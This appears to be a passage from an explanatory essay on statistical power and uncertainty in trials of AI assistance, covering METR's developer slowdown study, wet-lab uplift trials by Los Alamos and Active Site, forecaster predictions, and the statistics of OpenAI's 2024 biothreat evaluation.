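The right column depends on the claim. Random assignment of tasks is enough to support the claim "Allowing AI slowed these 16 developers down on work like this", for which the standard error is 0.079. The claim "Allowing AI slows experienced open-source developers down" is about people who weren't in the trial, so its standard error should include the second term. With τ = 0.3 and a correction for having only 16 people, the 95% interval for that claim runs from about 5% less time to 50% more, which includes the possibility of no effect.

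Becker and colleagues draw the same distinction in a footnote on standard errors. The first version of their paper used the simplest kind, which assumes that random variation has the same spread on every task. The current version drops this assumption but still treats the tasks as separate units. The usual alternative is to cluster the errors by developer, which allows for anything that one developer's tasks have in common, including how that developer responds to AI. They argue that clustering is not clearly needed, because they randomized tasks rather than developers and the developers were not a random sample. They add that clustering is appropriate for anyone willing to treat the developers as a random sample.

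They also report intervals with clustering, which are similar to those without it. If τ were 0.3, the clustered standard error would normally be about 40% larger than the ordinary one (slightly more than the formula implies, because the developers did between 2 and 28 tasks each, so for this purpose they count as fewer than 14 people). Personal effects among these developers therefore probably varied less than that. But an estimate of spread from 16 people is rough, and even a test designed for the purpose would detect a τ of 0.3 only about 60% of the time in a trial like this one. A two-stage bootstrap, which resamples the developers at random and then the tasks within each developer, gave somewhat wider intervals. It tends to overstate the uncertainty because it counts some of the luck of individual tasks twice.

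The results for individual developers reveal little about whether AI helped some of them. Becker and colleagues estimate that 75% of the developers were slower with AI, but with 15 tasks per developer, the standard error for one developer is about 0.31. If AI slowed every developer by exactly 19%, about 28% of them would still appear faster by chance. The 12-to-4 split is therefore what one would expect if all 16 responded identically, and it is also compatible with a τ of 0.3.

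In a note on how it presents its research, METR (2025) describes the finding that AI slows developers down as "less statistically robust" than the finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them. The estimates support this. The slowdown is 0.17 in log time, or 2.2 standard errors from zero. The gap between the 20% saving developers believed they had made and the 19% increase METR measured is 0.40 in log time. Leaving aside the uncertainty in the developers' average belief, that gap is about five standard errors, or nearly four if τ is 0.3.

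Besides a larger τ, METR's recruitment is a reason for caution about generalizing to other developers. The formula assumes that the participants are a random sample of some population, but METR recruited its participants through its professional networks, online forums and emails to active contributors, and they had to be willing to do half their tasks without AI. One of them said afterwards that they would be unlikely to agree to that again.

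### When everyone does the same task

The same reasoning applies to tasks. Psychologists have long faced this problem because their participants often respond to words or pictures that the experimenter picked, and a result may hold only for those items. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers should choose stimuli by the same criteria as participants. A replication should therefore use a new set of comparable stimuli. The new set should often be larger, because the paper also warns that the original number may give too little power.

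In a trial of AI assistance, the tasks are the stimuli. AI may write a standard web server in seconds but be useless for a bug that depends on an undocumented decision from years ago. Suppose the effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log time, and every participant does the same task. With enough participants, researchers can measure the effect on that task as precisely as they like. But the effect on one task will typically differ from the average over all similar tasks by 0.3, so a 95% interval for a typical task extends by a factor of exp(1.96 × 0.3), or 1.8, in either direction. Even if the trial measured a speed-up of 1.5x without error, the effect on a typical task could be anywhere from 0.83x to 2.7x, and adding participants would not narrow that range.

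The Google trial, in which 96 engineers did one programming task, gave an adjusted interval from 0.97x to 1.67x. That interval applies only to that task. If effects vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, the interval for similar programming tasks runs from about 0.67x to 2.4x. METR's pilot has the same limitation because it used a fixed research task.

Adding tasks narrows the range quickly at first. The factor of 1.8 falls to 1.34 with four tasks and to 1.16 with sixteen. The number of tasks also limits a trial's power, however many people take part. If AI speeds up typical work by 1.3x and everyone does the same four tasks, the power to detect an average effect on that kind of work can't exceed about 42%. With sixteen tasks, the limit is about 94%. Both limits assume that the researchers already know how much the effect varies between tasks. If they have to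 estimate this from four tasks, the limit is much lower.

This problem largely disappears in METR's trial because each of the 246 tasks was different. Variation in AI's effect from task to task is another source of random variation in the results, and the measured spread of about 0.6 already includes it. The drawback is that differences in difficulty stay in the data except where the forecasts capture them. When several people do each task, some with AI and some without, the analyst can remove those differences entirely by comparing times within each task. A trial with a dozen or more shared tasks can have both advantages, provided that the experts can do one another's work, which maintainers of unrelated code bases usually can't.

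As with people, the relevant population of tasks depends on the claim. A safety researcher may care about only one step in a dangerous procedure, in which case that one task is the whole population. The large sample of tasks in METR's trial represents only certain work. The developers left out code review and design discussions, and because they had split up larger jobs, one of them described the tasks as coming from "the small end" of their usual work.

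### Finding out who benefits

An average effect near zero could mean that AI makes little difference to anyone, or that it helps newcomers and hinders veterans. Managers and safety researchers often care more about how the effect differs between groups than about the average. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and measuring it takes a far larger trial than measuring the average effect.

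Suppose an analyst splits METR's 246 tasks into two equal groups, say bug fixes and new features, and estimates the effect of AI in each. Each estimate uses half the data, so its standard error is √2 times that of the overall effect. Subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again. The difference between the two effects, called the interaction, therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect (0.153 against 0.077).

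Interactions are also usually smaller than average effects. In the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman poses an exam question about a study with 80% power for its main effect and an interaction half as large. The interaction has twice the main effect's standard error, so it is a quarter as many standard errors from zero, and its power is only about 10%. Restoring the power to 80% takes 4² = 16 times the sample. A later post with the same title (2023) sets out this argument in steps.

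METR's trial had 80% power to detect an average speed-up of 1.24x. If that were the true average, and AI sped up new features by 1.31x and bug fixes by 1.17x, METR would need about 3,900 tasks, or nearly 8,000 hours of expert work, to detect the difference between the two types of task with the same power.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumption that the interaction is half the main effect. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, considers a first study that finds an effect and a second that tests whether some condition removes it. If the first study had 80% power, a second with as many people per group has only 51% power, even if the condition removes the effect completely. If the condition removes 70% of the effect, the second study needs four times as many people per group and four groups instead of two, so a study of 100 people needs a follow-up with 800. In trials that test two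 treatments at once, the required sample also grows quickly as the interaction shrinks. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* lists a total sample of 664 for an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations and 10,624 for one of 0.15.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and judged that five probably contributed. Developers seemed to lose more time on familiar kinds of tasks and on tasks that required no reference material. This fits the developers' remarks that AI helped most with unfamiliar work. But the researchers collected ratings of familiarity and need for reference material only for the later half of the tasks. With about 120 tasks split into two groups, the effects would have to differ by a factor of 1.8 for an 80% chance of a significant interaction. Becker and colleagues say they lack the power for these comparisons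 and call the analysis speculative. Testing many factors also produces false positives. With 20 independent tests of factors that make no difference, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%.

A single person can decide a comparison between developers. Becker and colleagues grouped the tasks by how many hours the developer had used Cursor at that point, and found no clear trend up to 50 hours. Above 50 hours they found a speed-up of about 25%, which suggested that developers benefit from AI if they keep using it, but only one developer was in that group. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer had been slower with AI, and adding their tasks to the group reduces the speed-up to roughly zero.

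Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another doesn't show that the effects differ. Suppose AI slowed bug fixes by 25% and new features by 13%, with about 123 tasks of each kind. The first result would be just significant and the second would not, but the difference between them would be only two-thirds of its standard error. Data Colada suspects that so many small studies report interactions because researchers make this mistake and because they try many splits of the data and keep one that gives a significant result.

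In METR's trial, AI did not slow developers down on the third of tasks where they had forecast the largest savings from it, and the slowdown grew steadily as the forecast saving shrank. The developers were wrong about the average effect but may have known where AI would help more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger TFD, gives some support for this from METR's later experiment. TFD estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. METR considers that experiment's results unreliable because many developers declined to work without AI.

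The direction agrees with the first trial, but the numbers are weak evidence of a difference. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after a simpler measure gave odd results, and after noticing that a high threshold made the difference larger. TFD openly says this, and wanted high estimates to explore how much the missing developers and tasks could matter. The post gives no standard errors. If tasks varied as much as those in the first trial, reliably detecting a difference between 12% and 5% would take more than 7,000 tasks, even with groups of equal size.

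TFD also estimated how much the effect varied between developers, using a model in which each developer's effect is drawn from a common bell curve. The model moves each developer's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the developer did few tasks, so luck distorts the results less than it would distort 16 separate estimates. The average speed-up in this model was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%. These figures suggest a moderate τ, probably below 0.3. But the model also makes developers look more alike than they are, and a developer who thought AI was doubling their speed had good reason to stay out of the experiment. TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it helped those at the top of the observed range. This gave an overall speed-up of about 20%, which depends more on the assumption than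 on the data.

### From one trial to other trials

Another team's trial would differ from METR's in its recruits, tools, instructions and kind of work. If the true effect varies between trials, then METR's is a sample of one trial, just as a single task shared by every expert is a sample of one task.

A Bayesian reanalysis of the trial tries to quantify this. It assumes that true effects vary from trial to trial around an average for all trials of this kind, and that chance then shifts each measured result. One trial isn't enough to estimate how much the true effects vary, so the analyst used estimates from fields with many trials of similar questions, drawing on 276 collections of medical trials and six collections of economics trials. Within those collections, true effects typically had a standard deviation between trials of 0.22 in medicine and 0.31 in economics.

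With the scatter from economics, the 95% credible interval for the average effect (the range that contains it with 95% probability, given the model, the prior and the data) runs from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. The probability that AI slows developers down on average across all trials of this kind is between 66% and 79%, depending on which scatter the analyst borrows. The interval for METR's own trial barely changes, at about 2% to 39% more time with AI. The finding about these developers therefore still holds, but how far it extends is uncertain.

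Most of the interval's width comes from having only one trial. If the standard deviation between trials is exactly 0.31, relying on one trial adds that much uncertainty, four times the trial's own standard error of 0.079. This simpler calculation combines the two and gives an interval from 36% less time to 123% more. The reanalysis gives a wider interval because it also treats the standard deviation between trials as uncertain. Under the tightest of its medical assumptions, the interval shrinks to between 29% less time and 70% more.

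The figure of 193% therefore depends mainly on the borrowed scatter, and a reader who thinks that trials of programmers resemble one another more than trials in economics do can reasonably use a narrower interval. The analyst suspects that AI's effects vary even more than those in economics, because AI only assists with some tasks but can take over others completely. Six collections of economic trials are also weak evidence for a forecast about AI tools. But anyone who applies METR's interval of +2% to +39% directly to other developers and other tools is assuming that the scatter is zero, which is much less plausible. Measuring the scatter requires more trials. Ten trials of 25 tasks each, in ten different settings, would estimate the average effect more precisely than one trial of 250 tasks. With a standard deviation of 0.31 between trials, the standard error for that average would be about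 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the single trial.

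## Trials scored by success or failure

METR could compare completion times because the developers in its trial finished their tasks. In trials that test whether beginners can do laboratory work at all, many participants never finish, so researchers often record only whether each person succeeded.

### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Everyone attempted the same three-day task of making bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five with AI completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

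The threefold difference comes from only four successes. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would divide four successes at least this unevenly. If AI made no difference, the same four people would have succeeded in either arm, and random assignment only decided which arm each of them was in. With five places in each arm, there are 210 equally likely ways to assign the four people to places. The number of ways to get a particular split is the number of ways to place the successes in one arm multiplied by the number of ways to place the rest in the other.

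| Successes with AI | Successes without AI | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 23.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 | 3 | 5 × 10 = 50 | 23.8% |
| 0 | 4 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2.4% |

The two-sided p-value adds up the probabilities of all splits no more likely than the observed one. These splits account for 110 of the 210 ways, so p = 0.52. Only a 4-to-0 split of the four successes would have brought p below 0.05, to 10/210, or 0.048.

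If the true success rates are 60% and 20%, as observed, a trial of this size gives a significant result only about 14% of the time. Even if nobody could do the task without AI, about 83% of people would have to succeed with it for the trial to have 80% power.

Participants who failed could try again, and experts briefly helped those who were stuck. After two attempts, four of five participants had succeeded with AI and three of five without. (The paper's text mentions only one additional success in the group without AI, but its participant-by-participant results show two.) With only three failures among ten people, no split between the arms could have been statistically significant. A chemical analysis then confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. The gap between the arms is 40 percentage points or 20, depending on which of these outcomes one uses. Romero-Severson and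 colleagues call the pilot underpowered and argue that such studies should aim for detailed description instead of formal tests.

### When nobody succeeds

Suppose twelve people attempt a dangerous task with AI and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n people all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

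If none of twelve people succeed, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 22%, so a model that helps one beginner in five to succeed could still produce no successes in such a trial. For larger groups of n people, the limit is about 3/n, or 3% for a hundred people. In RAND's red-team study, none of the eight teams with AI wrote a plan that scored as satisfactory. That count alone is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%, but most of the scores were far below the threshold, which makes such a high rate less plausible.

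Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest putting at least 100 people in the AI group if the concern is a very persistent attacker, for whom help that works about 1% of the time may be enough. But at a true success rate of 1%, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of producing no successes. A group needs about 300 people to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

### Why low success rates reduce power

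Pass/fail scoring counts someone who just missed the pass mark the same as someone who never got started. *The use of continuous data versus binary data in MTC models*, a paper on combining arthritis trials, describes a trade-off in which turning graded outcomes into yes or no simplifies interpretation but reduces power. The loss depends on where the pass mark is. *Checking assumptions*, a paper on measuring sex and gender in health research, gives an example in which splitting an explanatory variable at its median is like discarding 36% of the data, and the loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle. The same is true of an outcome that follows a bell curve, at least for small effects. If only 5% of people pass, the loss is like discarding about 78% of the data.

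If AI makes people 1.5x faster, a trial with 50 people per arm and a standard deviation of 0.7 in log time has about 80% power to detect the speed-up by comparing times. If researchers record only whether people finish within a limit that half would meet without AI, the same speed-up raises that share to 72%, and the power is about 60%. If only 5% would meet the limit without AI, the same speed-up raises that share to 14%, and the power is about 35%.

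For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the sample needed for 80% power is approximately

people per arm = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one takes about 430 people per arm, or about 470 with Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious. Distinguishing 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 per arm, so a gap of five percentage points is easier to detect at low success rates than near 50%. Doubling a small base rate (the share of participants who succeed without AI) is still hard to detect because it adds so few percentage points.

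| Base rate | People per arm to detect a doubling | Smallest rate with AI that 75 per arm can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 20% |
| 10% | 200 | 27% |
| 20% | 80 | 40% |
| 30% | 40 | 52% |
| 40% | 20 | 62% |

This makes it hard to choose a task. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that few or no people can complete without AI, because a task that most people can already do leaves little room for improvement. They thought their own task was too easy. Their advice works well if AI makes the task manageable. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes 46 people per arm, while detecting the same rise from 50% to 70% takes 90. But if most people fail even with AI, the trial has almost no successes to compare, and researchers cannot know beforehand whether this will happen.

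### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, faced this problem in a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 beginners, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. After giving them all a four-hour course on using language models, Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm they came from.

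The trial had five tasks, ranging from handling small volumes of liquid to measuring RNA. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production), which model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

Requiring success at all three tasks makes the base rate low even if each task is fairly easy. The planners assumed success rates without AI of 53%, 58.5% and 42%. If the tasks were independent, about 13% of people would succeed at all three. The planners expected people who did well at cell culture to also tend to do well at virus production, which raised the figure to 18.8%. They expected 40.4% with AI. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, they needed about 75 people per arm, and they recruited that many.

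| Task | Assumed: without AI, with AI | Observed: without AI, with AI | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53%, 58% | 55%, 69% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5%, 85.5% | 18%, 16% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 42%, 63% | 12%, 18% | 0.192 |
| All three | 18.8%, 40.4% | 6.6%, 5.2% | 0.759 |

The assumption about cell culture without AI was nearly right, but the other two tasks were far harder than expected. Four people with AI and five without completed all three tasks. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants can substantially change such a result. Two more successes with AI would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. For a significant result, the AI arm would have needed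 13 successes instead of four.

The result looks much more precise in percentage points. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, which clearly excludes the 21.6-point gain the planners had assumed. But from a base rate of 6.6%, a gain of 6.9 points would double the success rate. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not enable a large share of beginners to do this work in eight weeks, but weak evidence about whether they doubled the small share who succeeded.

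After the trial, the researchers recalculated its power using the observed base rate. They expressed the effect as an odds ratio, where the odds are successes divided by failures. The power was about 36% for an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, and 73% for an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to 17.4%. The original plan had assumed an odds ratio of 2.9, so the lower base rate alone cut the power for an effect of about that size from 90% to roughly 70%. If AI had instead multiplied the success rate by 2.15, as the plan also assumed, the power would have been only about 45%. These figures are approximate because the base rate comes from five successes and could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

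A co-author of the trial, which cost $1.9 million, writes for METR (2026) that this base rate was one of its main results, because specialists had disagreed about how many beginners would succeed. The article gives a 15-percentage-point uplift as an example of what a future trial might find. That is about the smallest rise from a base rate of 6.6% that another trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting with a two-sided test.

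### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for success at all three core tasks:

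| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected AI to help, and the virologists were furthest from the actual rates. This comparison also has a small-sample problem, since there were only 17 virologists. Their forecasts did not differ significantly from everyone else's for either the AI arm (p = 0.065) or the other arm (p = 0.18). When Parry and colleagues resampled the respondents at random, the three groups kept the same order in more than three-quarters of the samples.

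The planners set the sample size before the survey, but the forecasts show how much that size depended on the planners' assumptions. With the same one-sided test and 90% power, the overall medians of 12% and 27% would require about 115 people per arm, and the superforecasters' forecasts of 8% and 16% would require about 280. If the superforecasters had been exactly right, a trial with 76 or 77 people per arm would have failed to detect the doubling more than half the time.

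After seeing the results, respondents lowered their forecasts for future trials. For a repeat with newer models, the median forecast of the success rate with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Telling 11% from a base rate of 6.6% would take about 650 people per arm. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical result of 25% with AI and 5% without, a difference that a trial of the original size would be large enough to detect. Given that result, the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

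### What finer measurement recovered

The trial produced far more data than its nine successes, and the clearest signs of a benefit came from cell culture, which more than half of the participants completed. The completion rates were 69% with AI and 55% without. This difference was just short of significance in the one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. This second comparison is less reliable because AI may affect who keeps attending.

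Time to success adds information because a pass-or-fail score counts success in the third week the same as success in the eighth. The researchers averaged the number of days people took to succeed at cell culture, counting the full length of the study for those who never did. The average was six days shorter with AI (p = 0.02), but this was the most favorable of several comparisons. The researchers found no significant difference in this average for any other task or for the three core tasks together.

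The researchers had also set an intermediate milestone for each task in advance. A larger share of people with AI reached it in cell culture (75% against 64% without AI), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA measurement (18% against 9%). In virus production, 13% of each group reached it. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The researchers then divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and recorded the furthest step each participant reached. Dividing a measurement into more categories generally preserves more power, as *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* explains for risk factors. The gain for outcomes can be large. Detecting an odds ratio of 2 takes about 400 people per arm when the base rate is 6.6%, about 130 when around half of all participants succeed, and about 100 when participants are spread evenly over five steps. The last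 figure assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same factor. The researchers made the same assumption when they fitted a separate ordinal regression for each task. The probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

For 21 of the 22 steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Active Site's own summary counts 17 steps, with the AI arm ahead on 16. The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, and the same people worked on all the tasks. A few unusually persistent participants in the AI arm could put it ahead at nearly every step. Early progress also matters less if it does not lead to success, and in molecular cloning the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last.

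Another analysis combined successes and failures from all five tasks in a single Bayesian model that allows for differences in skill between participants. Like TFD's model of developers, it moves each task's estimate towards the average, so tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. For the three core tasks together, the estimated risk ratio was 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a new task of the same general kind, it was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

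On a logarithmic scale, the interval for the core tasks is about half as wide as the one from the nine successes alone. Narrowing it that much by recruiting would have taken nearly four times as many people. The added precision comes from the model's assumption that AI's effects on the different tasks are related. The estimate also moved from 0.79 to 1.32, mostly because of individual tasks where people with AI did better. The pooled estimate deserves less weight if AI's effect on cell culture is a poor guide to its effect on cloning. Five tasks also provide little data on how much the effect varies, so the forecast for a new task depends heavily on the model.

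These results deserve different amounts of trust because the researchers chose some of the analyses before they saw the data and others afterwards. They registered the trial before it began, with a one-sided test of success at all three core tasks. They later made several changes, all before learning who was in which arm. They replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test, because the original is unreliable with so few successes, and lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to reach it. They also eased one requirement in molecular cloning and the condition for moving on from the first task. Their plan included success rates for individual tasks and, as exploratory outcomes, times to success, but did not correct for testing several outcomes. The researchers built the pooled model after seeing the low success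 rates, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* does not list the step-by-step model among the planned analyses. Because the evidence for a benefit comes mostly from these later and secondary analyses, it is not a firm finding, though it is a good reason to run another trial.

Scoring by steps also requires someone to decide what counts as passing each step. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues in November 2026, reanalyzed the AI arm's work on molecular cloning. At one step, participants had to choose the right materials. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as passing, but many of them had requested several items, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt and found that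 only 33 had used the right combination.

Four of those 33 then used an unsuitable method, and 12 of the remaining 29 (41%) succeeded. On the original count, about a fifth of those who had passed the earlier step succeeded, which suggests that beginners mostly lacked practical skill. On the new count, wrong choices, often based on wrong advice from the AI, account for much more of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Comparing the two arms at this step would require coding both arms' notebooks by the same rule, because participants with AI may have been more or less likely than the others to request extra items.

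## How to read significant and null results from small trials

Readers of small trials can err by taking a significant estimate at face value, because underpowered trials mostly reach significance when chance has inflated the estimate. They can also err by treating a non-significant result as proof that AI made no difference.

### Why significant estimates tend to be too large

Suppose that allowing AI makes tasks take 10% longer, an effect of 0.095 in log time, and that a trial measures this with METR's standard error of 0.079. An estimated increase must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant, which is 0.155 in log time, or 17%. An estimate equal to the true effect would therefore not be significant. About 23% of repeats would produce a significant estimate, and those estimates would average 0.20 (a 22% increase), which is 2.1 times the true effect in log time.

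Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio, or Type M error, for magnitude. A significant estimate in the wrong direction is a Type S error, for sign. To calculate how common these errors are, an analyst assumes a true effect and works out what repeats of the same trial would report. For a standard error of 0.079, the results are:

| True increase in time | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
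|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 9.4 | 24% |
| 5% | 9% | 3.9 | 5% |
| 10% | 23% | 2.1 | 0.3% |
| 19% | 60% | 1.3 | almost none |
| 25% | 81% | 1.1 | almost none |

Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%. The average estimate over all repeats, significant or not, is still correct. The bias appears when journals, reporters or readers pay attention only to the significant results.

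METR's estimate of a 19% slowdown is just above the threshold. That estimate would be typical if the true slowdown were 19%, and typical among significant results if the true slowdown were 10%. The trial's data cannot settle which row of the table applies, so Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed effect come from outside the trial. They illustrate this with a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios finds differences of around one percentage point. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from this survey would overstate the difference by a factor of 8 on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

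Smaller trials need a larger observed speed-up to reach significance, about 1.8x with 12 people per arm. If AI truly makes people 1.3x faster, any significant speed-up from a trial of that size will normally be more than twice the true effect in log time.

Power this low is common in some fields. In neuroscience, *Power failure* (Button and colleagues, 2013) found a median power of 21%, and *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* cites a median of 8% for the brain-imaging studies in that survey. *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalyzed the survey's 730 studies and found that power varied too much for one median to describe. Power was extremely low where the combined evidence showed no effect, which is partly unavoidable because a study of any size has only a 5% chance of a significant result if the true effect is zero.

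### A large effect retested

Website owners can repeat a small trial with millions of users, which makes it easy to measure how much the small trial exaggerated an effect. A 2023 article in a consumer research journal reported that rounding the square shapes on a web page raised the share of visits with a click by 55% (p = 0.037). The trial had 919 visits, with 53 clicks in one arm and 32 in the other.

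Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, tested rounded buttons on three other websites, with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each. The estimated increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them significant. The sites and buttons differed from the original, and an exact repeat is impossible because the original website no longer exists. But Kohavi and colleagues doubt that these differences could explain a roughly hundredfold gap. They calculate that if the true increase were 2%, a significant increase in the original test would be about 28 times too large on average, or about 56%, which is almost exactly what the article reported. By the same calculation, about 40% of significant results would have favored square buttons.

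They also suggest imagining that the studies had appeared in the reverse order. Few readers who had already seen three null results from millions of users would change their minds because of 919 visits.

Trials of AI assistance are less prone to exaggerated results than website tests of button corners, because AI can plausibly change working time by tens of percent, far more than a change to button corners could affect clicks. But exaggerated effects also occur outside website tests. Kohavi and colleagues cite a project that repeated 100 psychology studies with high power and found effects half as large on average as the originals.

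Researchers disagree about how useful these calculations are. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he would not typically use them, because he does not want to summarize results by significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, given how firmly the 2014 article recommends them. The calculations work well as a warning about a design, but they don't provide a factor for correcting its estimate. Dividing METR's estimate by 2.1 would assume that the true slowdown is 10%, but the trial was run to measure the true effect.

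### OpenAI's 2024 trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet, so each of the four cells had about 25 people. The experts given GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders who did not know which participants had used AI scored the answers out of 10.

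With AI, experts scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness. Students scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

That verdict depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI ran a separate one-sided test for each combination of five outcomes, five tasks and two groups, or 50 tests in all. The Bonferroni correction limits false positives by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, so correcting for all 50 would lower it from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people per arm, that raises the minimum detectable effect from about 0.7 to about 1.2 standard deviations. The trial would then miss an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations more than 75% of the time, compared with 20% without the correction. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged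 that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate, and Marcus argued that one test of total accuracy would have answered it. His objection is strong, and total accuracy would also have been less noisy than any single task because it combines all five. But OpenAI had five outcomes and two groups, and its report mentions no registered plan that made total accuracy the main outcome. Choosing total accuracy after seeing the results would bring back the problem the correction is supposed to solve. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by naming one main outcome in advance.

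Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He pointed out that experts with AI did better on all five tasks, which has a 1-in-32 chance of happening if each task is a coin flip. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent, just as the steps in Active Site's trial are not. He also noted that four of 25 experts with AI reached a high score on one task, compared with one of 25 without. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.35 for that difference.

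Even with the correction, the result did not prove that GPT-4 was harmless. If OpenAI's footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the 95% confidence interval could extend as high as 1.9 points and no lower than about −0.2. Most of that range is a benefit, and the upper end would be substantial on a ten-point scale. OpenAI itself wrote that the model may help experts find information and that the trial could detect only very large effects. It also warned that in tests of dangerous capabilities, missing an effect may be much worse than a false alarm, which is a reason to use a less strict correction.

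The distinction was easily lost in public accounts of the results. Marcus quotes a Bloomberg report that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk. Walsh said that OpenAI and RAND had both concluded that chatbots gave no advantage in planning misuse, but cautioned that neither finding was conclusive.

### Power calculated after the trial

After a non-significant result, some researchers check whether the trial had enough power by assuming that the true effect equals the estimate they just obtained. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that this "observed power" is only the p-value in another form. In a simple two-sided test, a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of 50%. The commuter's p-value of 0.18 corresponds to about 27%, and the 0.64 in RAND's red-team study to about 8%. Any non-significant result therefore has an observed power below about 50%, so researchers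 can always blame the sample size.

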